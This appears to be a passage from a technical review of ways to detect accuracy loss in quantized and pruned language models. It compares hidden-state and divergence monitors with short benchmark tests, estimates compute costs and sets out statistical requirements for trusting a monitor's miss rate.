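Lin and Sun compared PRISM with the loss gap. They computed both for 12 variants of Llama-3.1-8B, using between 8 and 512 reference texts from each benchmark. They then checked how well each small sample reproduced the ranking by loss gap on all 512 texts. The table shows the Spearman correlations, averaged over three random draws. The PRISM bound here is the version that includes a rotation.

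| Texts per benchmark | PRISM bound | CKA drift | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.932 | 0.903 | 0.795 |
| 32 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.825 |
| 128 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| 512 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 1 (by definition) |

With eight texts, the bound ranked the variants clearly better than the loss gap did, and the gap needed 128 texts to do as well. Eight MMLU questions provide only eight scored tokens. Lin and Sun suggest that the bound is steadier because it uses 4,096 numbers per token, while the gap uses one. It is probably also steadier because distances between hidden states can't be negative, so they don't cancel across tokens as increases and decreases in loss partly do in the gap.

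On Qwen3-8B-Base, the bound's advantage over the loss gap disappeared with more texts. With eight texts, the bound scored 0.827 and the gap 0.755, but the gap reached 0.878 with 32 texts and 0.928 with 128, while the bound was still at 0.827 with 512. A developer who can find a hundred suitable texts therefore has little reason to prefer the bound for ranking. CKA did nearly as well as the bound on both models, so the benefit comes from hidden states in general more than from PRISM. The target was the loss gap itself, so the experiment doesn't show which measure better predicts wrong answers.

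### Why perplexity can miss changed answers

Loss can track accuracy poorly even when it is measured on plenty of text. Xu found that the Pearson correlation between perplexity and accuracy after low-rank compression was 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.75 on PIQA, 0.68 on ARC-Easy, 0.62 on ARC-Challenge, 0.45 on WinoGrande and only 0.20 on BoolQ.

Accuracy depends on which option the model ranks first, while perplexity depends on how much probability it gives to the text. If compression halves the probability of every option, the loss on each rises by 0.69 but the answer stays the same. Xu attributes the differences between tasks mainly to scoring. On HellaSwag, the model scores each option by the probability of a whole passage, which is close to what perplexity measures. On BoolQ, the score depends only on the single token "yes" or "no". WinoGrande also excludes questions that a model could answer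 from superficial word statistics, which weakens the link between fluency and accuracy.

This explanation is plausible, but BoolQ is the only one of the six tasks with single-token scoring, so the effect of scoring is hard to separate from BoolQ's other features. Xu also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, not on the answer options, so the connection is indirect even for HellaSwag.

Perplexity is also a poor guide for comparing different models. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), the uncompressed Qwen3-4B had worse perplexity than Phi-2 (26.7 against 20.7) but better average accuracy on four benchmarks (64.2% against 61.7%). A perplexity threshold that suits one model could therefore reject a more accurate one.

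### Flips and KL divergence

Accuracy, like average loss, can hide changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, answers that go from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, two of the schemes flipped 12% to 30% of answers.

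The gains from changed answers nearly balance the losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily. A 4-bit variant changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the variant loses 30 of them. It also changes 53 wrong answers, and about 18 of those become right if a third land on the correct option. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

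Counting flips requires an answer key. KL divergence does not, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. If $p_{tv}$ and $q_{tv}$ are the probabilities that the original and the variant give to token $v$ at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,v}p_{tv}\,\big(\ln p_{tv}-\ln q_{tv}\big),\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t,v}\big|p_{tv}-q_{tv}\big|.$$

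The second quantity, total variation, is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Neither KL divergence nor total variation can be negative at any position, so changes don't cancel as they do in the loss gap. Lin and Sun included neither in their small-sample comparison, although KL divergence is the most obvious alternative to a hidden-state score. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips.

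*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows how the two quantities relate to changed predictions. It reports how often the most likely next token changes under teacher forcing in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. If the leading token is ahead by $\delta$, it can change only if the total variation at that position is at least $\delta/2$. This is because the probability it loses and the probability its rival gains must add up to at least $\delta$, and neither amount can exceed the total variation.

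KL divergence is harder to interpret. It grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so the share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. A variant with four times the divergence therefore changes about twice as many tokens. The relationship also depends on the text. If one token out of 100 has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01 and at most one prediction has changed. A divergence of 0.01 at every token gives the same average but could change several predictions. On GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, a given KL divergence corresponded to about half as many changed tokens as on ordinary Wikipedia text.

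Felicio then checked pairs of variants whose rates of token changes differed by at least 10%. KL divergence misordered only 0.2% of pairs when the variants came from the same model and were tested on the same text. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation. A developer choosing between variants of one model can use either measure.

### Changed answers and worse answers

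None of these measures distinguishes a harmful change from a harmless one. Felicio reports two pruned variants of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10) and changed nearly the same share of tokens. The variant pruned by weight magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) found the same problem in quantized versions of a Qwen model and the coding model Devstral. Among the mildly affected variants, KL divergence correlated with the number of changed answers (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but only weakly with whether the changes were for the worse. It was a good indicator of quality among badly degraded variants, where most changes are harmful. Those variants accounted for most of the correlation between KL divergence and quality in the full set.

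*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result for KL divergence. As increasing amounts of noise were added to six models, accuracy held steady while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly in a straight line. A developer could therefore measure accuracy at one level of damage, calculate the slope, and set a KL divergence threshold for the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. This assumes that every variant loses accuracy at the same rate, but Felicio's two pruned variants clearly did not. The safe range is also narrow. In Felicio's study, 4-bit variants made by simple rounding had a median KL divergence of 0.108, more than ten times the limit.

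### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci instead test a variant on a few tasks and infer how it will do on the others. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the four kinds of random damage described earlier, they applied Wanda, GPTQ and SparseGPT, which prunes weights and adjusts the rest to compensate. The 16 tasks had 300 questions each and ranged from adding two numbers to MMLU. The models answered in four formats: choosing between candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON (a structured data format), and writing it twice. Wang and Bagci registered their main predictions, with pass marks, before running each test.

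They first corrected every score for guessing, as in the earlier MMLU example. If $a(d)$ is a model's accuracy after an amount of damage $d$, and $\kappa$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of ability that remains is

$$c(d)=\frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa}\approx e^{-n\,h(d)}.$$

The right-hand side is their model of the decline. The strength $h(d)$ is the same for every task, and the exponent $n$ measures how fragile a task is in a given format. A task with twice the exponent of another keeps 64% of its ability when the other keeps 80%, and 25% when the other keeps 50%. The model is called rank-one because the logarithms of the scores form a table in which each entry is the product of one number for the task and one for the damage level.

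Tasks failed in much the same order whether a model was compressed or randomly damaged. Within a model, the fragility of tasks under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation between fragility under compression and under random damage was 0.875. This is surprising because compression methods choose what to remove or round based on its effect on sample text.

The answer format mattered as much as the task. Under compression, the median exponent was 1.4 times as large for a bare answer as for choosing between candidates, 2.1 times for JSON and 6.5 times for writing the answer twice. A task that keeps 80% of its ability when the model chooses between candidates would keep about 73% with a bare answer and 23% with the answer written twice. Much of the loss from writing the answer twice reflects broken formatting rather than lost knowledge. At intermediate damage,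 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

Format and guessing also explain some of the apparent weakness of generated answers in earlier studies. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed. Shrestha and colleagues found a gap in retained accuracy of 0.27 to 0.40 between classification and generation after layer pruning. Correcting for guessing reduced it to between 0.06 and 0.25.

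### Answer margins

Measurements on the original model, before compression, can indicate which tasks are likely to fail first. Wang and Bagci measured each task's answer margin, the average gap in log-probability between the correct candidate and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier in every model, with Spearman correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. The original model's accuracy on a task was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. Two tasks can both start at 90% accuracy, but one can be more fragile because its correct answers have smaller margins.

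The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that damage shifts the margin $m$ of a question by $\sigma\xi$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbance and $\xi$ is random. The answer stays correct as long as $m+\sigma\xi>0$, so the chance of survival depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$. The rank-one model also requires the logarithm of the remaining ability to be a task's number multiplied by a damage level's number. A function of a ratio can split up in this way only if it is a power, which gives

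$$n\propto\mu^{-\beta}$$

for a task with typical margin $\mu$. If $h$ grows with the variance of the disturbance, $\beta$ is 2. In the eight models, the median estimate was 1.95, though individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. With $\beta=2$, doubling the margin divides the exponent by four, so a task with twice the margin keeps 84% of its ability when the other keeps 50%.

Margins worked much less well for individual facts. Among capitals and science questions that the original model answered correctly, a question's margin correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with whether the correct answer survived compression. Whether the answer survived random damage was a much better predictor (0.58 to 0.71). Facts with rarer answers tended to be lost first, so a test of well-known facts will underestimate how much a variant has lost.

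### Forecasting from four tasks

To predict actual scores, Wang and Bagci needed the strength of the damage to each variant. They estimated it from four tasks: WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and copying a nonsense word. If $c_j$ is the ability that remains on calibration measure $j$, with exponent $n_j$, the estimated strength and the predicted accuracy on another task are

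$$\hat h=\frac{\sum_j n_j(-\log c_j)}{\sum_j n_j^2},\qquad \hat a=\kappa+(a(0)-\kappa)\,e^{-n\hat h}.$$

The table shows the average error on the other 12 tasks for each source of the exponents. Each range covers the three compression methods.

| Source of the exponents | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random damage to the same model | 11.0–11.8 |
| Random damage to other model families | 11.7–12.5 |
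| The original's answer margins, with format effects from other models | 13.3–14.2 |
| The original's accuracy | 18.5–20.5 |
| None (every task declines equally) | 20.0–21.3 |

The second row is the most useful to a developer because exponents from other model families worked nearly as well as the model's own. Once someone has published those exponents, the developer only has to test each variant on the four calibration tasks.

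An error of 11 or 12 points is still too large for choosing between good variants and missed the registered target of 10. Wang and Bagci point out that two random runs of the same damage differed by 11.7 points, so a much better forecast may not be possible at these levels of damage. They made predictions only for variants that kept between 10% and 90% of their ability on the median measure. For milder compression, they report only that the exponents still put the losses in roughly the right order (0.55 to 0.65).

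The shared order broke down in two places. Under GPTQ, the order in one model said almost nothing about the order in another, with a median correlation of 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. A developer therefore can't assume that tasks which survived GPTQ in one model will survive it in the next. (The borrowed exponents in the table still worked for GPTQ because they came from random damage.)

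The forecast's other failure is on long answers. Wang and Bagci compared the effects of noise and Wanda pruning on GSM8K, coding, instruction following and function calling in four models. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same fragility ranking, short of the required 12. GSM8K became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. The forecast therefore doesn't cover the reasoning failures that a developer most needs to catch.

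Wang and Bagci also tested whether a developer could detect damage without answer keys. They used each of three signals to fit a curve predicting loss of ability in seven models, then applied it to the eighth. The signals were the rise in loss on a fixed text, KL divergence on that text and the rate of template errors. $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −0.88 for loss, −0.15 for KL divergence and 0.38 for template errors. All three fell short of the registered target of 0.5. The signals may still be useful for ranking variants of one model, but a threshold set on one model evidently doesn't carry over to another. Wang and Bagci conclude that detecting damage requires labelled questions or human oversight, though they did not test any hidden-state measure.

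### Short tests of written answers

A developer who has to use labelled questions anyway can test the variant on a small part of a reasoning benchmark. This measures reasoning directly, because the variant has to write its own solutions. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used a random sample of 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.

The number of questions needed depends on the benchmark. *MINCE* (2026) estimates it from the full results of seven models by simulating random subsets of different sizes and recording the largest gap between the subset score and the full score. It then picks the size beyond which adding questions does little to reduce the gap, and uses one fixed random subset of that size for every new model. On MMLU and GSM8K, using the results of three models instead of seven gave about the same subset size. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum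 Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tested 7,372 subsets and found that the error fell steeply as subset size increased, then levelled off in the low hundreds of questions. With one three-question subset, a model's estimated score was off by 81.9 points.

Testing the original model on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a subset that happens to be easy is usually easy for both models. Only the flips then matter, meaning the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If compression did no net harm, flips in both directions would be equally likely. Suppose that 20 of 200 answers flip, 15 for the worse and 5 for the better. The variant has lost five percentage points, and a split at least that bad would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact one-sided McNemar test. *When LLMs get significantly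 worse* (2026) used it on combined results from several datasets to detect a drop of only 0.79 points in a variant of Llama-3.1-8B.

Detecting a small loss in accuracy still takes many questions. If a share $f$ of the answers flips, the standard error of the change in accuracy on $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. If 12% flip, the low end of what Dutta and colleagues found on GSM8K, the margin of error with 200 questions is nearly five points. At that rate, it would take about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point loss, which Liu and colleagues class as risky. If 30% flip, it would take about 2,600, twice as many as the GSM8K test set has. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that published comparisons of quantized and full-precision models routinely use too few questions.

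Severe damage is much easier to detect with a small test. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. On 20 questions, the original model would get about 15 right and the pruned model about four. A test of 200 questions would also easily distinguish Felicio's two pruned Gemma variants, which KL divergence could not tell apart.

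An internal measure would therefore be most useful for detecting drops of a few points, where a short test is unreliable. Lin and Sun did not compare PRISM with such a test. PRISM's ranking was also weakest among the moderately compressed variants, where drops of that size are most likely.

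## What monitoring costs and when it saves work

Even a monitor that ranks variants no better than a short test could be worth running if it is much faster. Lin and Sun timed scoring and generation on 256 GSM8K prompts, using a single RTX 5090 graphics processor (GPU). Scoring the reference solutions with teacher forcing took 8.9 seconds. Having the model write its own solutions took 556.7 seconds, or 62.6 times as long.

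This saving applies only to benchmarks with written answers. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU already need only one forward pass, as Lin and Sun point out.

The factor is 62.6 because the model wrote 53,457 tokens, about twice the 26,341 in the reference solutions, and each written token took about 31 times as long as each scored one. Lin and Sun call the factor a minimum because they cut off 34 answers at 1,024 tokens. But those 34 answers make up 65% of the generated text, and the other 222 averaged 84 tokens. Lin and Sun attribute the long answers to base models that never produce an end-of-text token, so a rule that stopped the model once it had given its final answer to a problem would probably remove most of the extra text. If all 256 answers had averaged 84 tokens, and time had fallen in proportion, the factor would be about 25.

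### Why writing is slower than scoring

To generate one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 16 GB. Nvidia's H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 4 milliseconds and a thousand-token answer at least 4 seconds, however fast the chip does arithmetic. In a teacher-forced pass, the GPU can read each weight once and use it for every token in the text.

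Generating several answers at once (batching) lets them share each read of the weights, but small batches still leave most of the chip idle. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), generating one to eight answers together takes 1 to 8 arithmetic operations per byte read, while an H100 can do about 300 in the time it takes to read a byte. A 4-bit variant has about a quarter as many bytes to read, so with suitable software its test should run faster than the original's.

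Lin and Sun say that batching and faster software speed up both sides equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Measurements from large installations contradict this. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20 GPUs. Each GPU generated 43 tokens per second when writing one answer at a time and 675 when writing 32 at once. At full load, a machine with eight GPUs processed 16,500 input tokens or generated 5,700 output tokens per second, so it processed input only 2.9 times as fast as it generated output. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a ratio of 2.3 on H100s. If an 8-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, the factor on GSM8K would be about 5 or 6 instead of 62.6.

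Reasoning models restore much of the difference in time between the test and the screen because their answers are long. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 15,434 tokens per competition problem, 98.8% of them generated. If the reference solution has 500 tokens, the model writes about 30 times as many, so even if each token takes only 2.3 times as long to generate as to screen, the test takes about 70 times as long as the screen. Batching also helps less with long answers, because each answer has its own KV cache, which the GPU must reread at every step. For this reason, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory speed limits attention during generation at any batch size.

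*Pause and Reflect* (2026) reports that generating sets of reasoning texts on one A100 took between 2 and 123 hours, depending on the model and dataset. Scoring the texts by perplexity then took between 14 minutes and about 2 hours.

### Storing and decomposing the numbers

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits takes up about 8 KB. In Lin and Sun's tests on Llama, 512 texts contained 511 scored tokens for MMLU and 52,184 for GSM8K. The last layer's states therefore take up about 4 MB for MMLU and 430 MB for GSM8K. Keeping all 32 layers for GSM8K would take nearly 14 GB per variant.

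PRISM doesn't require that much storage. Without a rotation, its similarity score is a sum over tokens, so the developer can store the original model's last-layer states once and discard each variant's states as soon as they have been used in the sum. The stored states also make KL divergence practical. Storing every logit for the GSM8K texts would take about 13 GB, but the developer can recalculate the logits from the hidden states and the output head.

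Monitors that use a spectrum also need a singular value decomposition. For an $m\times n$ matrix, the time grows as

$$O\big(\min(m^2n,\;mn^2)\big),$$

which is $O(n^3)$ for a square matrix, so doubling the width takes eight times as long. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, $n^3$ is about 69 billion, and a model has hundreds of weight matrices. Reading the weights is therefore not always quicker than running the model. Computing one model's spectral signature took Zhang, Prasad and colleagues more than five minutes, far longer than Lin and Sun's pass, though the two timings come from different set-ups. A forecast does need this calculation only once, for the original. Stable rank, which needs only the largest singular value, is cheaper still.

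Li, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Nuclear-Norm*, made an early attempt to avoid the decomposition. They replaced matrix entropy with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and approximated that by adding up the lengths of the matrix's longest columns:

$$\|A\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{D}\|A_{:,j}\|_2.$$

This reduces the time from $O(n^3)$ to $O(n^2)$. It was 8.6 to 24.3 times as fast for Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model took about 50 minutes instead of 16.4 hours.

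The approximation assumes that the columns are nearly at right angles, which is a serious weakness in a damage monitor. A matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a nuclear norm of 2, and so does the approximation. If both columns become (1, 0), the matrix collapses to one direction and its nuclear norm falls to 1.41, but the approximation stays at 2.

The speed-up also matters less for a developer who measures a set of prompts together. Matrix entropy took hours because it needs a separate decomposition for each text. Stacking the final hidden states of 100 prompts gives one 100 × 4096 matrix, for which $m^2n$ is only 41 million. PRISM without a rotation needs no decomposition, and in Lin and Sun's small-sample test its feature term ranked variants about as well as the rotated bound.

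### What a full test costs

Full tests of reasoning now take a lot of compute, mainly because researchers repeat them. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each, with 80 attempts per problem. This took 7,445 H200 GPU-hours, an average of 140 seconds per answer. At that rate, one attempt at all 120 problems takes 4.7 GPU-hours per model, or 93 for twenty variants. They list a batch size of 1, so larger batches could reduce this a lot.

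One attempt per problem is rarely enough to separate similar models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimated how many attempts are needed before a ranking of 11 models stops changing. The average was 27 attempts per problem on the Brown University contest and 44 on the Harvard-MIT one, and the AIME 2025 ranking had not settled after 80. Running twenty variants 44 times on each Harvard-MIT problem would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. Variants of one model may need more attempts, since their scores are often closer together.

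Commercial prices suggest that running the problem set once can be cheap when the hardware is kept busy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-27B at $1.56 per million output tokens. If that model wrote 15,434 tokens per problem, all 120 problems would cost about $3. A developer who needs only one run may not save enough to justify building a monitor.

Agent benchmarks cost more because the model works through many steps, often with tools. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites costs of $715 to $935 for one run of three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and up to $2,270 for a version with images. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a group of benchmarks at about $800. Most compressed variants would probably cost less to test, because small open models cost less to run than frontier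 ones.

Developers can also shorten the tests. Ndzomga used only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the agents' rankings. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to stop an agent's run once its outcome was predictable. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% but shifted agents' scores by an average of one or two points, which could hide a small loss from compression.

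### Screening twenty variants

Suppose a developer has twenty variants, and each takes as long to test as Lin and Sun's model. The developer can test all twenty, or screen them and test only the best five. In the table, the PRISM plan includes one extra pass for the original model.

| Plan | Screening (seconds) | Full tests (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all twenty | 0 | 11,134 | 11,134 | – |
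| Screen with PRISM, test five | 187 | 2,784 | 2,970 | 73% |
| Screen with 20 written answers each, test five | 870 | 2,784 | 3,653 | 67% |
| Choose five by bit width, test them | 0 | 2,784 | 2,784 | 75% |

Nearly all the saving comes from testing five variants instead of twenty. If $s$ is the time to screen a variant, $g$ the time to test it, and the developer tests $k$ of $N$ variants, the share of time saved is about

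$$1-\frac{k}{N}-\frac{s}{g}.$$

For PRISM, $s/g$ is only 0.016, so a faster screen would add almost nothing to the saving. If a more reliable screen let the developer test three variants instead of five, the saving would rise to 83%. If well-batched generation reduced $g$ to five times $s$, the saving with five tests would fall to 55%.

The third plan is a strong alternative to PRISM because it measures written reasoning directly and takes only 11 minutes longer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar approach called Flash-HELM, which runs a quick test on every model and reserves the tests that need more computation for the best candidates. On older benchmarks with short answers, 100 to 200 times less computation gave nearly the same ranking. On agent benchmarks, computation could be reduced only 2 to 3.5 times, so a reliable screen based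 on internal representations could be more valuable there.

The table leaves out the time needed for calibration. To set a warning threshold, the developer needs variants with both a monitor score and a full test result. Twenty of these take 20 × (556.7 + 8.9), or about 11,300 seconds. Screening saves about 408 seconds per later variant, so the developer must screen 28 more variants to make up that time, or 70 more if calibration uses fifty variants. If the developer would have tested the calibration variants anyway, monitoring adds only 8.9 seconds for each. For twenty variants that is 178 seconds, less than screening saves on one later variant.

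The earlier experiments showed that thresholds often don't carry over between models, so a developer who makes only twenty variants of each model might never save as much work as setting the thresholds takes. Testing the five best-ranked variants avoids this problem because it needs no threshold, but the developer still has to trust the ranking.

### Testing first or shipping untested

A developer with a calibrated threshold can test only the variants that raise no alarm, or can ship those variants without testing them. Suppose a share $\pi$ of variants fail, the monitor raises a false alarm for a share $\alpha$ of working variants, and it misses a share $\beta$ of failing ones. Let $V$ be the cost of discarding a working variant and $H$ the cost of a broken one reaching users, in the same units as $s$ and $g$. The share of variants without an alarm is

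$$u=(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)+\pi\beta,$$

and the expected costs per variant are

$$C_{\text{test}}=s+(1-\pi)\alpha V+ug,\qquad C_{\text{ship}}=s+(1-\pi)\alpha V+\pi\beta H.$$

If the developer tests before shipping, a miss wastes one full test, which then catches the failure. A false alarm is worse because it discards a good variant. If, for example, 60% of variants fail, the false-alarm rate is 10% and the miss rate is 20%, then $u$ is 0.48. With Lin and Sun's timings, the expected loss per variant is 276 seconds plus $0.04V$, compared with 557 seconds when every variant is tested. Screening is therefore worthwhile if $V$, the loss from discarding a working variant, is less than about 7,000 seconds, or 13 full tests. That is likely when several other variants are just as good, but not when the discarded one was the only one small enough for a phone. The developer can also lower $V$ by returning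 to the flagged variants if none of the others passes.

If the developer ships without testing, each miss reaches users. Comparing the two formulas shows that skipping the test is cheaper only when

$$H<\frac{u}{\pi\beta}\,g.$$

In the example, this limit is four times the cost of a test, or 37 minutes of GPU time. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for an H100, shipping a broken model would have to cost less than $1.55. A miss rate of 1% would raise the limit only to about $24, and establishing that rate would take many fully tested failures. With the same miss rate and an $800 agent test, the limit would be about $49,000. These limits assume that the full test catches every failure. They would be higher for a test that overlooks small losses, because skipping it would give up less protection.

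## What evidence would justify relying on a monitor

A developer who ships variants without full tests depends on the monitor's miss rate, and a high correlation between its scores and past losses is poor evidence of that. Better evidence would come from tests that a bad monitor would fail. A developer could require that the monitor:

- predicts failure for compression methods, model families and tasks that nobody used to build it or set its threshold
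- separates working variants from failing ones of similar bit width
- improves on a prediction from the loss and the compression setting
- gives its warning before a behavioural test of equal cost would, at the same false-alarm rate.

Methods that work under one set of conditions often fail under new ones. The adapter that let models report their own bit width did not work on unfamiliar quantizers, and the loop probes of De Negri and colleagues gave far fewer early warnings on new tasks. Averaging results can hide such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared formulas meant to predict how well a neural network does on new data. The formulas had similar average errors across experimental settings, but their errors in the worst setting differed more. A monitor should therefore have to pass on the model family and the compression method where it performs worst.

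### Why ranking ten variants is a weak test

Across the ten quantized Llama variants in the earlier MMLU table, which range from 2 to 8 bits, the Spearman correlation between Lin and Sun's bound and the loss gap is 0.84. (The 0.90 given earlier also counts a 16-bit copy of the model.) Ranking the variants by nominal bit width, with ties for equal widths, also gives 0.84. Among the four 4-bit variants, the bound puts only three of the six pairs in the right order, as many as random ordering would on average.

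A high correlation is almost unavoidable over such a wide range. Suppose that loss always rises as bit width falls, and that a monitor orders the widths correctly but guesses among variants of the same width. Spearman correlation without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a variant's two ranks. Guessing adds 1 to $\sum d^2$ on average for the two 8-bit variants and 10 for the four 4-bit ones. The average correlation is then 1 − 66/990, or 0.93, for a monitor with no ability to choose between variants of the same width. Lin and Sun make a similar point about their own comparison of scores, noting that any measure that rises steadily with distortion will produce nearly the same order.

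Pruning shows the same pattern. In *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, Andrew Zhang (2026) pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 32 ways, combining two methods, four sparsity levels and four choices of calibration text. Zhang scored each pruned model by multiplying the square of each removed weight by the average square of its input, summing the results for each of several types of text, and keeping the largest sum. Across all 32 models, the score's Spearman correlation with the rise in perplexity on the worst-affected type of text was 0.92. Among the four SparseGPT models at any one sparsity level, which differed only in calibration text, the correlation was 0.4.

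The same study found that broad choices carried over between models better than fine ones. Sparing the early layers reduced the worst rise in perplexity by 13% to 21% in Llama, SmolLM3 and Qwen models. A finer adjustment that helped Llama had inconclusive effects on the other two.

A fair test would use many variants of one bit width, made with different quantizers, group sizes and calibration texts. Four variants are too few, because a random ordering would be correct one time in 24. With ten, a correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

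### Comparison with loss and with a four-question test

To find out whether a monitor adds anything to the loss, one can calculate a partial correlation, which measures how closely the monitor tracks damage among variants with the same loss. If $M$ is the monitor's score, $L$ the loss gap and $F$ the drop in accuracy,

$$r_{MF\cdot L}=\frac{r_{MF}-r_{ML}\,r_{LF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ML}^2)(1-r_{LF}^2)}}.$$

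Suppose the monitor correlates with the accuracy drop at 0.85, the loss gap correlates with it at 0.88, and the monitor and loss gap correlate with each other at 0.93. Controlling for the loss gap, the correlation between the monitor and the accuracy drop is only 0.18, so most of the monitor's predictive information is already available from the loss.

Raju made this kind of check on a different problem, predicting how much a model's classifications can be changed by pushing its embeddings in a chosen direction. A version of Shesha that uses task labels had a partial correlation of 0.62 to 0.76 after controlling for how well the embeddings separated the classes, while the version without labels had less than 0.10. The drift results described earlier are raw correlations that don't control for the loss or the amount of noise.

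A monitor can also be compared with a behavioural test that takes the same time. In Lin and Sun's timings, one teacher-forced pass over 256 GSM8K problems took as long as generating about four answers. A developer could instead ask each variant four questions and reject any that gets fewer than two right. A model that normally scores 76.8%, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the tests by von Rad and colleagues, would fail this test 4% of the time. Their Wanda-pruned variant, which scored 19.5%, would fail it 83% of the time. To be worth using to find variants this badly broken, a monitor therefore needs a sensitivity well above 83% at a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

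Four questions are nearly useless for detecting smaller losses, since a variant whose accuracy had fallen to 70% would fail the test only 8% of the time. If the developer generates answers in large batches, so that the full test takes only five times as long as the pass, the same time is enough for about 51 answers. The best cut-off with under 5% false alarms would then catch about a quarter of such variants. A monitor has plenty of room to improve on this, so these are the variants to test it on.

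For live warnings, the PREWARN protocol already fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and counts only alarms before the onset.

### What a warning means when failures are rare

How far to trust a warning depends on how many variants fail. With the symbols used earlier, $\pi$ for the share of variants that fail, $\alpha$ for the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ for the miss rate, the share of warnings that are right is

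$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Raju measured Shesha's sensitivity as 90.2% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but on models altered with random LoRA adapters, so the figure may not apply to compressed models. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 variants fail, the monitor would flag about 45 of them and 47 or 48 of the 950 that work, so about half of its warnings would be correct.

| Variants that fail | Warnings that are right | Unflagged variants that fail |
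|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 13% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

When failures are rare, the last column looks reassuring mostly because of the low failure rate itself. If 1% of variants fail, 99% of unflagged variants would work even with a monitor that never raised an alarm. A developer should therefore judge a monitor by its miss rate, the share of failing variants it does not flag.

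### How many failures the test needs

A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance ($0.95^{59}$) of catching 59 independent failures in a row. To claim a miss rate under 5% with 95% confidence, a developer therefore needs to test the monitor on at least 59 failing variants with no misses. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 93 failing variants, and if it misses two, 124. Claiming a miss rate under 1% with the same confidence requires 299 failing variants and no misses.

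Even a good monitor would probably fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 failures only 30% of the time, so a developer may have to plan a test that includes more failures and allows a few misses.

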